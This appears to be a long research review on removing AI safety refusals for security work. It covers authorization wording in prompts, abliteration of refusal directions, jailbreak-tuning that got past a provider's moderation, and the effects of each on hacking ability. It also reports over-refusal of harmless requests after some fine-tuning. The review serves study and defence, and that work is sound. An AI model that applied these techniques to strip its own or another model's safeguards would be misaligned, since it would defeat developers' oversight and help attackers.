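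This is still a small effect in a small group. Judging by the published percentages, only about 135 of the 2,390 prompts contained a sign of authorization, so refusals fell by about eleven. Campbell and colleagues had no control in which the prompts were reworded but kept their claims. In the one example they print, the rewriting also changed the tool's stated purpose. In their appendix, they describe rephrasing the refused prompts. If they reran only those, refusals would almost certainly have fallen anyway, because models answer inconsistently and accept some requests on a second try.

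The evidence for the study's most striking result is even weaker. Among prompts that contained a word typical of attackers, models refused 50.0% of those with a sign of authorization and 28.7% of those without. By the same arithmetic, the 50.0% is based on roughly ten prompts.

It's also unclear how many of these signs were claims of permission. The researchers searched for keywords, including "authorized" and "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise) but also "our network", "competition" and "pentest". A student who mentions "our network" may not be claiming permission, and "defender", another keyword, could refer to Microsoft's antivirus program.

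The evidence on the other side comes from *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, in which Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B each made 100 attempts to break into the same deliberately vulnerable server. The first prompt described the work as an authorized security assessment. No refusal persisted after the controlling software restated the authorization once, but an audit of the logs found that no model had refused on grounds of content in the first place.

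All four hundred runs used the same prompt and the same target, so the experiment shows only that four models reliably accepted one request. It can't show that they accepted it because of the authorization, since no run left the authorization out. The study presents its result as support for the theory that safety training fails when helpfulness conflicts with safety, but the result is equally consistent with the models not classifying the request as harmful in the first place.

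*Rouxii* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing against decoy systems, found similar behavior. Open models that refused blunt offensive requests went ahead in up to 99% of certain decisions when the prompt described an authorized test and split it into small steps.

### Task, wording or model?

The results of the competition and the 400-run study are compatible. Campbell and colleagues compared refusals with and without a claim of authorization, while the 400-run study measured how often models refused when the claim was always present. A claim could slightly raise the chance of refusal and still leave it near zero for a task that models hardly ever refuse.

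The choice of model may explain part of the gap, because the two studies had no model in common. It can't explain the whole gap, since Qwen2.5-Coder-14B accepted this work but refused all of Carleo and colleagues' requests.

The task seems to matter more. The students typed questions into a chat, whereas the 400 runs consisted of technical work. Models rarely refuse technical work in benchmarks such as *PentestEval*, so an authorization claim has almost no refusals to prevent.

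Wording probably matters too, since a passing mention of a competition is very different from a full brief. The prompt in the 400 runs gave the model a professional role, stated the authorization, named the tools and listed the stages of the attack. This is closer to a complete template from the roleplay experiment than to a bare claim, and the complete templates were the ones that had large effects in that experiment.

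Jones and colleagues provide some support for this in the reasons models gave for agreeing to hack websites. On the most realistic sites, models most often cited the prompt's scope and rules of engagement, which set out what a tester may and may not do. For three weaker models, the assigned role of a security researcher was enough. These explanations deserve limited trust because the models gave them after the fact. In 69% of them, the models cited a defensive purpose that nobody had mentioned. Claude models often added that the user should disregard the help if the work wasn't authorized, which is unlikely to stop a criminal from using it.

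A proper test would give the same models the same tasks with and without a claim of authorization, both in a chat and as agents, and vary the role separately. *Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais) takes a step in this direction by including an authorized-prompt condition.

An attacker can make the same claim of authorization as a defender. Instead of relying on the user's word, the surrounding software can tell the agent who is logged in and what they may do. *SudoBench* (2026) tests whether agents act on this kind of information. In a sample of 500 cases where one of ten models had correctly refused, another model classified the reasons. The refusal cited the authorization information in 71.8% of cases and unrelated grounds in 10.0%, and the rest were ambiguous. The sample contains only correct refusals, so it doesn't show how often agents ignored the authorization information and went ahead.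 But it suggests that models can base a refusal on permission rather than on how a request sounds, provided that the information about permission comes from a source other than the person asking.

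## What does removing refusal from the weights change?

Abliteration changes the model rather than the prompt and, unlike fine-tuning, needs no further training. It works because refusal in many open-weight models depends on a simple internal signal.

### One direction

A chat model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, which each layer reads and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024) compared these states for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The difference between the average state for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones is a direction in the space of possible states. In each model, they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless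 ones. Chowdhury and colleagues later used the difference between averages to study roleplay.

A toy example with two numbers instead of thousands shows what erasing means. Suppose the state is *x* = (3, 4) and refusal lies along the first coordinate, so that the refusal direction is *r* = (1, 0). The amount of the state that lies along this direction is *x* · *r* = 3. Erasing the direction means subtracting that amount:

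*x* − (*x* · *r*)*r* = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4)

The 4 stays the same because it lies along another direction. A more alarming request with the state (9, 4) would also end up at (0, 4), so later layers could no longer use the first coordinate to tell the two requests apart. In a real model the refusal direction doesn't line up with a single coordinate, but the same formula works for any direction of length 1. Abliteration makes the change permanent by altering the weights so that the layers write little or nothing along the refusal direction.

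The surviving 4 stands for everything else in the model's internal state, including what it has learned about security. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, checked one kind of knowledge in OLMo-3, a small open model whose developer also published copies from earlier stages of training. Erasing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 0.25 to 0, while the model's score for moral judgment barely changed (0.73 versus 0.75). The earlier copies suggest this is because the representation of moral content formed during pretraining, while the refusal direction mostly appeared afterwards and hardly overlaps with it. OLMo-3 was a fairly easy case, since it refused only a quarter of the requests to begin with. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same edit only about halved the refusal rate, from 0.900 to 0.475.

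### Damage to other abilities

The toy example understates the edit's side effects, because later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones. Suppose a later layer adds the two coordinates. It gets 7 before the edit and 4 afterwards, even though the edit left the 4 unchanged. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of interference in real models in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Erasing one direction also weakened a second direction in later layers, although the two were at right angles.

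The side effects show up in some tests. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing the standard refusal direction lowered seven models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 3.0 to 8.3 points. They then used an optimization method to find another direction, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests. Erasing that one lowered the scores by only 1.8 to 4.4 points, so part of the original drop came from how the standard direction was chosen rather than from the loss of refusal itself.

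Some edits harm a model's abilities much more than others. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) reports that one edited model lost 18.81 points on grade-school maths problems. These problems take several steps, and an error in one step can carry through to the final answer.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues also found that a single direction doesn't account for all of refusal. They found cones of refusal directions in models from three open-weight families (Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3). In a cone, a few directions at right angles to each other control refusal, and so does any mixture of them in positive proportions. Every model they tested had cones with up to five dimensions, although more of the mixtures worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose.

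A cone doesn't prove that refusal has several separate mechanisms, because directions at right angles can still affect each other. The researchers therefore searched for directions that keep their strength when the others are erased, and found several. In Gemma-2-2B, erasing at least four of these together produced more harmful answers than erasing the standard direction.

This is consistent with the 2024 finding. Subtracting one average from another captures every average difference between harmful and harmless requests, so the resulting direction can combine several mechanisms. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached much the same conclusion in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* by comparing the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B before and after extra safety training. One dominant direction predicted refusal, while smaller ones responded to features such as hypothetical stories and roleplay.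 In one example, a direction that responded to words like "imagine" and "fictional" counted slightly against the dominant refusal direction. The example is a single prompt that the researchers wrote themselves, but it fits the large effect that fictional and professional scenarios had in the roleplay experiments.

Refusal is also spread across the network. Pan and colleagues found that safety training changed early layers along only one direction, but later layers along more than one. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) studied models that send each piece of text through a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Many of the largest open-weight models have this design. Subtracting a refusal direction from the combined output of a layer made three such models comply with 65% to 95% of harmful requests. A direction taken from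 just one expert achieved 78% of this effect on average when the researchers could choose where to apply it, but only 54% when they had to apply it at the same place as the combined one. The experts most active on harmful prompts didn't reliably provide the most effective directions. Refusal in these models seems to be unevenly distributed, with some parts contributing a lot but no single part controlling it.

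If refusals of different subjects use different directions, someone could in principle remove refusals of security work and keep the rest. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* gives some evidence that they do. It reports separate directions for refusals of eleven kinds of request, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. Most pairs of directions partly overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

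The study's attempts at removal are harder to interpret. Erasing the direction for crime-related requests reversed between 14.1% and 48.3% of refusals in a mixed set of prompts, depending on the model. Erasing a direction that combined all eleven kinds of refusal reversed between 69.5% and 87.1%. The mixed set covers every kind of refusal, so the lower figures could mean that the crime edit mainly affected crime-related refusals or that it was weak. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives a clearer example of selective removal. In Gemma-2-9B, suppressing either of two parts of refusal mainly reduced refusals of the corresponding kind.

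### Editing 24 models

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, tried to remove only security refusals from 24 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All three researchers work for Cracken AI, which sells offensive security tools, and they wanted the best possible model for authorized attacks. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that a company can remove security refusals and leave the model otherwise safe.

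The direction was found by comparing harmful requests about security with harmless ones. Keeping both sets on security was meant to isolate the intent to attack, because comparing dangerous subjects with safe ones would pick up refusal in general. Early attempts used more general examples, and the edit removed refusals across all subjects.

Even with the better examples, the edit was barely selective on average. At the strongest setting tested, refusal of cybercrime requests, the target, fell by a mean of 15.5 percentage points and a median of 11.5. Refusal of misinformation requests fell by a mean of 22.3 points, although none of the examples were chosen to target misinformation. The mean falls for the five subjects other than cybercrime averaged 14.0 points, almost as much as for cybercrime. Hadetskyi and colleagues suggest that refusal is easier to remove for some subjects than for others.

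The averages hide large differences between models, and size doesn't explain them. Refusal fell the most for Qwen3-8B, by 38.9 points, but it fell by only 1.4 points for Qwen3-14B, a slightly larger model from the same family. The refusal rate of Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion parameters, didn't change.

Hadetskyi and colleagues think that the method of safety training best predicts how many refusals a model loses. Models trained directly on pairs of better and worse answers lost the most, while those trained with GRPO, a method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other, typically lost few. However, every GRPO model in the study came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and almost every other training method was also used by only one developer, so the study can't separate the effect of the training method from other differences between developers. Qwen3-8B also lost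 more refusals than most models despite its GRPO training.

A model that resisted this edit may still be vulnerable to others. Hadetskyi and colleagues report that other tools can remove refusals from Mistral-Large, but they do so across all subjects. A model may have resisted the selective edit because its refusals are robust, or because it doesn't represent security refusals separately enough for the edit to isolate them. *INSEP* (2026) compares seven training defences designed to resist such edits.

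### Two results for Kimi K2

Hadetskyi and colleagues had the most success with Kimi K2, a model with about 1 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They tested it on their own set of prompts and on a second set taken from three public benchmarks. The table shows how often the model refused before and after the edit.

| Subject | Researchers' own test | Test from public benchmarks |
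|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity or cybercrime | 100% → 7% | 88% → 51% |
| Misinformation | 100% → 88% | 98% → 74% |
| Illegal goods or activities | 100% → 56% | 91% → 85% |
| Privacy violation | 100% → 44% | Not included |
| Violence | 100% → 75% | Not included |
| Explicit content | 100% → 100% | Not included |
| Chemical and biological harm | Not included | 100% → 88% |
| Harassment and bullying | Not included | 88% → 74% |
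| Copyright | Not included | 50% → 40% |

The edit removed nearly all security refusals on the researchers' own test, but on the public test the model still refused about half of the cybercrime requests. The most likely explanation is that the edit removed refusal for requests similar to the examples used to make it, which were mostly about CTF-style hacking, rather than for security as a whole. Hadetskyi and colleagues also noticed that the edited model complied less the further a request was from those examples.

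The lower figure from the public test is evidence that the edit missed part of the subject it was aimed at. Both tests show that it also affected other subjects. On the researchers' own test, the edited model stopped refusing 56% of privacy requests and 44% of requests about illegal goods. On the public test, it stopped refusing 12% of requests about chemical and biological harm. These results don't fit the paper's claim that a company can make this change "without compromising other ethical boundaries".

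The 13-fold selectivity ratio that Hadetskyi and colleagues give when comparing security with privacy doesn't hold up either. The remaining refusal rates were 44% for privacy and 7% for security, a ratio of about six. Dividing the 93-point fall in security refusals by the remaining 7% gives about 13, but that calculation leaves out privacy.

Security refusals fell by 93 percentage points on the researchers' own test, while refusals on the other five subjects fell by an average of 27. On the public test, the figures were 37 and 13. Security refusals fell about three times as much as the others on each test, so the edit was roughly as selective on the public test but much weaker. The edited model still differs from publicly available "uncensored" versions of Kimi K2, which refused at most 20% of requests on any subject.

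The spillover figures are also imprecise. On the researchers' own test, the percentages for the other subjects all match a whole number of answers out of 16, which suggests that each subject had only 16 harmful prompts. If so, one answer would change a rate by about six percentage points.

Security refusals may be easier to isolate than some others because their direction overlaps less with those for other subjects. In five of the models, the researchers measured a separate refusal direction for each subject. The cosine similarity between security and the other subjects ranged from 0.56 to 0.70, while the similarity between violence and illegal goods reached 0.94. In the toy example, if security refusal lies along (1, 0) and refusal of another subject lies along (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.6. Erasing the first coordinate leaves (0, 0.8), or 80% of the second direction's length. With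 a similarity of 0.94, only about 34% would remain.

These percentages measure length rather than refusal rate, so they don't predict how a real model will behave. The five models also didn't include Kimi K2. Two of the five, Mistral-Small and Llama-4-Scout, hardly responded to the edit, so a fairly distinct direction doesn't guarantee that someone can remove it.

Kimi K2 may be an exception. It was the only one of the 24 models in which refusals fell clearly more for cybercrime than for any other subject. Hadetskyi and colleagues got the method to work on Kimi K2 before trying it on the rest, which gave that model an advantage.

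### Non-refusal and knowledge are weak measures of hacking ability

Hadetskyi and colleagues detected refusals by searching for 31 text patterns, such as "I cannot". They first removed the model's written reasoning, so that a response wouldn't count as a refusal if the reasoning mentioned refusing but the final answer complied.

Phrase matching can still miss refusals in unfamiliar wording, and an edit can itself change how a model words its refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports that suppressing part of refusal in Gemma-2-9B's late layers changed its responses from statements like "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings like "This is a dangerous request". A search for first-person refusals could count such a warning as compliance. The fall to 7% may therefore overstate how often Kimi K2 agreed to help, and it doesn't measure the quality of that help.

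Hadetskyi and colleagues checked whether the edits had damaged the models by using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 academic subjects. DeepSeek-V3 lost the most, 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no other model's score changed by more than 0.006. This is decent evidence that the edits didn't wipe out general knowledge. But a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly and still be unable to write a working exploit, use hacking tools or recover when an attack fails. Zabihi and Pelaseyed tested hacking directly, with different models, and found no consistent advantage for abliterated versions.

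## Does the method of removing refusal matter?

Abliteration requires the model's weights, but fine-tuning can also be used on closed models, because some companies let customers upload their own training data. In jailbreak-tuning, some of that data pairs jailbreak prompts with harmful answers. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training data that was 2% harmful got past OpenAI's moderation and cut GPT-4o's refusals by up to 95.8%.

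An attacker who wants to alter a closed model therefore has little choice of method. With an open-weight model, the attacker can use either method, and the important difference is how capable each one leaves the model.

### Six models changed in two ways

Halloran made a jailbreak-tuned and an abliterated version of each of six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Three were ordinary models and three were their reasoning counterparts, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The refusal rates below come from 323 harmful requests on general subjects. The help rates come from 1,000 cyberattack requests in Meta's CyberSecEval 3 test. GPT-4o judged whether each answer would help the attack.

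| Model | Refused: original | Refused: jailbreak-tuned | Refused: abliterated | Helped attack: original | Helped attack: jailbreak-tuned | Helped attack: abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% | 98.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% | 93.0% | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% | 80.5% | 60.1% | 81.9% |
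| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 92.7% | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 59.0% | 82.3% | 82.4% |

Neither method was consistently better at removing refusals. Jailbreak-tuning removed more in three models and abliteration removed more in the other three.

For Qwen3-4B, help with cyberattacks rose from 67.7% to about 98% with either method. Removing refusal could barely raise the rate for Llama-3.1-8B, which already helped with 98.1% of the cyberattack requests as released, even though it refused 98.4% of the general harmful requests. A model's refusal rate for general harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to hacking requests.

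Halloran concludes that abliteration produces models "far more capable of aiding in malicious activity". The cyberattack results support this only weakly. The share of requests that models helped with was on average 5.4 percentage points higher for abliterated models than for jailbreak-tuned ones, but the gap falls to 2.1 points without the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B.

In that model, jailbreak-tuning lowered help with cyberattacks from 80.5% to 60.1%, even though the model refused far fewer general requests. Its average score on general tests fell by only 2.8%, but the share of its summaries with factual errors rose from 38.7% to 69.3%. The tuning may therefore have damaged longer answers in ways the general tests mostly did not detect.

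Another test favoured abliteration more clearly. Each modified model had to write jailbreaks against two safety-tuned models, with up to 20 tries at each of 200 goals. The abliterated version beat the jailbreak-tuned one in 10 of 12 pairings. In six of the 12, the jailbreak-tuned version did worse than the unmodified model.

### Why did fine-tuning do more damage?

Halloran also gave the models seven tests of common sense, knowledge and instruction following. Average scores fell by 13.4% after jailbreak-tuning and by 2.2% after abliteration. The largest single loss was in instruction following, where jailbreak-tuned Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 79.9 to 30.9.

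Jailbreak-tuned models also made more factual errors. The share of council meeting summaries containing such errors rose by 41.2 percentage points on average after jailbreak-tuning but fell by 1.7 points after abliteration. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, error rates rose by 8.9 points after jailbreak-tuning and 3.6 points after abliteration. Wollschläger and colleagues had also found some damage from abliteration on this test.

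Jailbreak-tuned Llama-3.1-8B got facts wrong in 96.7% of its summaries of council meetings, but GPT-4o judged that it helped with 97.7% of the cyberattack requests. Nobody ran the attacks, so the model probably scored well because answers could pass without being correct, not because it was much more accurate about hacking. The help rates near 98% are therefore better evidence of willingness to help than of ability.

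The damage to general ability may also have little to do with removing refusals. The harmless 98% of Halloran's training data consisted of book passages for the model to continue, which is poor practice for following instructions or summarizing a meeting. Halloran didn't train a model on the book passages alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from them and how much came from the harmful examples.

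Dombrowski and colleagues made such a comparison. Written answers to trivia questions scored 10 to 30 points lower after fine-tuning, whether the data was harmful or harmless. Abliterated versions of the same models answered about as well as the originals. This suggests that the training itself caused most of the drop, so someone with better data and gentler training settings might avoid much of it.

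Abliteration's small effect on general ability is better established. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports changes of −4.2 to +0.9 percentage points across 42 edited models. It also suggests that not every non-refusal is dangerous help. In its main experiment, 16.8% of the edited models' answers were neither refusals nor, according to an automated classifier, harmful.

### Retraining an abliterated model

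Halloran then tried to undo abliteration by fine-tuning the edited models on 243,000 harmless instruction-following examples. All six refused more often afterwards, and the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B refused more than it had before abliteration. The models also became worse at writing jailbreaks, by 37.5% on average according to the paper's introduction and 45.3% according to its results section.

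Retraining didn't reliably reduce help with cyberattacks, which fell in half of the models and rose in the other half. It is also only useful to someone who has an abliterated model and wants it to refuse again, so an attacker would skip it.

### Released ability or a newly learned task?

Fine-tuning looks far better in *Ablating Safety*, where David and Gervais changed three small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters). They removed refusal directions while the models were running, without editing the weights. For the fine-tuned versions, they trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and left the original weights unchanged. The table gives averages over the three models. An answer counted as spillover if it used procedural language and wasn't a refusal.

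| Change | Security score | Security refusals | General score | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 17% | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Prompt stating authorization | 0.47 | 11% | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 11% | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| One refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 11% | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.51 | 9% | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Trained on harmless general tasks | 0.50 | 14% | 0.88 | 0.30 |
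| Trained on authorized security tasks | 0.87 | 0% | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Trained to suppress refusals | 0.87 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Removing one refusal direction raised the security score by only 0.04, which may be noise. Removing a random direction raised it by 0.01 and reduced security refusals by the same amount. In a pilot with fewer prompts, removing the refusal direction lowered the security score of all three models.

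The evidence for a rise in spillover is stronger. Spillover rose from 0.10 to 0.47, or from 3 answers in 30 to 14, while the random edit left it unchanged. When David and Gervais repeated the test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, spillover rose again, from 0 to 0.53. The original models refused few of the security tasks, so the edit mainly affected requests that they were right to refuse.

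Removing four directions gave a similar security score with no extra spillover. This is surprising because a more thorough edit would be expected to remove more refusals of every sort. David and Gervais also found that increasing the strength of the edit or the number of directions didn't reliably improve the results, and they describe these edits as fragile.

Training on authorized security tasks raised the score to 0.87, but most of this gain can't have come from removing refusals. The original models refused 17% of the security prompts. Suppose that training had turned every refusal into a perfect answer and left all the other answers as they were. The score would then have been at most:

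0.46 + 0.17 = 0.63

At least 0.24 of the 0.41 gain must come from better answers to prompts the models already attempted, even if every newly attempted answer was perfect. If the newly attempted answers had been only as good as the rest, the score would have been about 0.46/0.83 = 0.55. The exact bound of 0.24 depends on the phrase matcher, which may have missed some soft refusals.

The adapter trained to suppress refusals also scored 0.87, with the same spillover, so explicitly aiming to suppress refusals did not raise the score. Both adapters learned from 240 examples of authorized security work, and practice on such work is the obvious explanation for their shared gain.

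The scoring probably magnified the effect of practice, since a model trained on similar tasks can learn to mention the required concepts. On the four repair tasks where David and Gervais ran the code, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model passed one, and each adapter passed two. The model also passed two after four refusal directions were removed, even though that edit had barely changed the security score. None of these versions refused any of the four tasks, so the extra pass didn't come from fewer refusals either.

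If a fine-tuned model beats its original by a wide margin, some of the margin may be skill it learned during fine-tuning. A security firm may not care whether the model learned a skill or already had it, but the difference matters for measuring how much ability safety training hides.

### Losing refusals by accident

The adapter trained only on harmless general tasks tripled spillover from 0.10 to 0.30, even though none of its training data was about security. Each figure is based on only 30 answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral, where attacks succeeded more often after fine-tuning on maths problems, sentiment labels or code.

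*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when training rewards a model for answering harmless requests it used to refuse, the model may learn to refuse less in general, including when requests are harmful. The paper's experiments support this, but the effect depended on how strongly the model had refused the training requests beforehand and whether it could learn a narrow exception instead. Training on ordinary harmless data weakened refusals comparatively little.

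This is a particular risk for security fine-tuning, since legitimate security work involves many harmless requests that sound harmful. It may also explain why David and Gervais found so little spillover from their security adapter. Their models already answered most of the security prompts, so the training had few refusals to remove. A model that refused most of them might lose more of its refusals on other topics, although nobody has tested this directly.

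Many security datasets also contain attack instructions. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on 54,928 security questions and answers, covering subjects such as malware, phishing and previously unknown software flaws. The models improved by an average of 14 percentage points on the full 10,000-question version of a multiple-choice security test, but became easier to attack in all ten categories of a safety test. For prompt injection, in which an attacker uses the model's input to make it misbehave, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.95 to 0.15, where 1 is fully secure.

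The same three researchers repeated the experiment with a different testing tool in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (2025). Fine-tuning raised failure rates in all four models and all seven categories they tested. Mistral 7B's failure rate for prompt injection rose from 9.1% to 68.7%. The categories include misinformation and leaks of private data as well as harmful compliance, so the results show a general loss of safety rather than a loss of refusals specifically.

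Neither experiment included a model trained only on the defensive part of the data, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the attack instructions and how much from fine-tuning on security data of any kind.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, tested the effect of the training data's subject more directly. They fine-tuned each copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 harmful examples from one of three datasets. Two datasets were about code and security, and the third covered general harms. The general dataset weakened refusals of malicious coding requests the most, and models trained on it complied with 92% to 98% of those requests on three tests. A company that screens customers' training data only for hacking content would miss data that can remove refusals of hacking requests.

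Fine-tuning can also make refusals less coherent instead of removing them. After training on one of the security datasets, the model gave harmful content in 22 of the 32 cases where it was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal. A search for refusal phrases could easily count those answers as safe. The main experiment fine-tuned five models on the general harmful data. Afterwards, they fully refused 59% of harmless requests that only sound risky, up from 4%, but complied with 95% of malicious coding requests.

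Tian and colleagues set out to produce a harmful model, so their results don't show what a careful company should expect. *DataRx* (2026) cites earlier research that found that benign users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident when they fine-tune for a specific task.

### What reduced the loss

ElZemity and colleagues rewrote the training data, keeping the technical content but adding warnings about misuse, statements about the law and explanations of how defenders use the information. Models trained on this version had lower failure rates than the original models in six of the seven categories. Misinformation was the exception, with failure rates of about 19% to 22%, compared with 15% to 18% for the original models and 73% to 78% after ordinary fine-tuning.

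Several commercial models refused to add the warnings because the material looked malicious, so the researchers used DeepSeek-R1, partly because it had fewer safeguards. They say their method preserves technical usefulness, but they report no test of the resulting models' security skill, only failure rates and running times.

Adding examples of proper refusals to the training data can also help. *DataRx* cites evidence that a few are enough to reduce the loss. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many examples make a model reject harmless requests, which would defeat the purpose of training a security assistant.

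Another option is to remove the training examples that cause the damage, if they can be found. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) looks for examples that push a model's weights in the same direction as unsafe answers would. In one test, this method separated insecure code from closely matched secure code with a score of up to 0.865, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among harmless-looking data, the study identifies direct answers and records of failed tool use as possible causes, both of which are presumably common in logs from security agents.

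A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can build protection into the training. Tian and colleagues added two goals to every training step. One preserved the model's original pattern of first words in response to eight harmful requests, and the other trained it to refuse each one in full. Across five models, ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data raised compliance with malicious coding requests from 52% to 95%. With the protection, compliance was 23% after fine-tuning, and the models wrote correct code more often than the originals did. The method only works if the company controls the training, because someone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model without it.

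Safeguards outside the weights can also make up for weak refusals. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cisco security model with no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction-tuning. It refused or safely handled 54.25% of 400 harmful prompts, compared with 62.75% for Meta's general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B. A system prompt with safety instructions raised Cisco's figure to 93%, and a separate filter raised it to 98.25%. A filter also raised the figure for Cisco's earlier security chat model from 92% to 99%, according to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which notes that users can change or override the built-in system prompt.

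## Do models without refusals finish more security work?

A model can agree to help with a security task and still not finish it. It has to open the right files, run commands, detect when something has gone wrong and try again, and it can fail at any of these steps.

### Thirty small tasks

In May 2026, David and Gervais published a direct test of whether unrestricted models finish more of this work. They wrote 30 small tasks around pieces of code with planted flaws, six for each of five jobs: finding a flaw, checking whether the running program could reach it, showing that it could be triggered, confirming that a patch blocked it, and writing a report for the people who would fix it. The agent worked in a contained test environment, and a program checked each result against the known answer.

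The researchers compared four official models with third-party versions that refuse less. Two are from Gemma 4, Google's 2026 family of open-weight models. The larger has 31 billion parameters and the smaller has about 25 billion, though according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card, the smaller uses only 3.8 billion at a time. The other two, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024. Each version attempted every task five times, for 150 runs per version. The official Gemma 31B also repeated all 150 runs under each of two other prompts, bringing the total to 1,500.

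| Model | Tasks completed: official | Tasks completed: unrestricted | Evidence score: official | Evidence score: unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 3.27 | 3.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 1.64 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 2.80 | 0.21 |

The evidence score gives one point for opening the right file and one each for naming the file, the function or other symbol, the type of flaw and the supporting evidence. A program awards the points by matching text, so a high score means the agent mentioned the right things.

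The Gemma gains are probably real. Five attempts at the same task aren't independent, but even in a test that groups attempts by task, gaps this large would arise by chance only about 2% to 3% of the time. Qwen's drop from eight successes to three could easily be chance.

The unrestricted version of Llama failed at using the tools in 124 of its 150 runs, compared with 35 for the official version. Abliteration can impair multi-step work. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that it typically lowered reasoning models' scores on hard, harmless tests by 5% to 30% in relative terms. But Halloran's abliterated models, which included Llama-3.1-8B, lost little on general tests. A failure rate this high suggests a fault in the particular copy or in how it was packaged.

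### Why did the Gemma models improve?

Refusals don't explain the difference in results between the official and unrestricted Gemma models. The larger official model never refused in its 600 logged runs, and the smaller one didn't refuse either.

Gemma can refuse when it works as an agent. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for AI agents. The model refused 94.5% of the requests in ordinary chat and 67.3% when instructed to act through tools. David and Gervais's small, contained tasks apparently didn't look harmful enough to make it refuse, just as other technical benchmarks rarely lead to refusals.

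The official model's reports were less precise. In one task, both versions opened the correct file, which contained a path traversal flaw (a mistake that lets a user reach files outside the intended folder). The official version wrote a plausible report but named the wrong function, while the unrestricted version named the right one and explained how the flaw arose. Across all runs, the unrestricted version named the expected function or other symbol 81% of the time, compared with 41% for the official version.

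David and Gervais gave every model 12 ordinary coding tasks and 8 short repair exercises to test whether safety training makes a model vaguer about security without making it refuse. If it did, the gap between the unrestricted and official versions should shrink on ordinary programming, but it grew. The unrestricted Gemma 31B completed 40.0% of its runs on the coding tasks and 37.5% on the repairs. The unrestricted version of the smaller Gemma completed 51.7% and 25.0%. The official versions of both models completed none.

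It is strange that this model failed all 100 runs of simple programming. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page lists its score as 80.0% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, with reasoning mode on. The test set-up was probably a poor fit for the official version.

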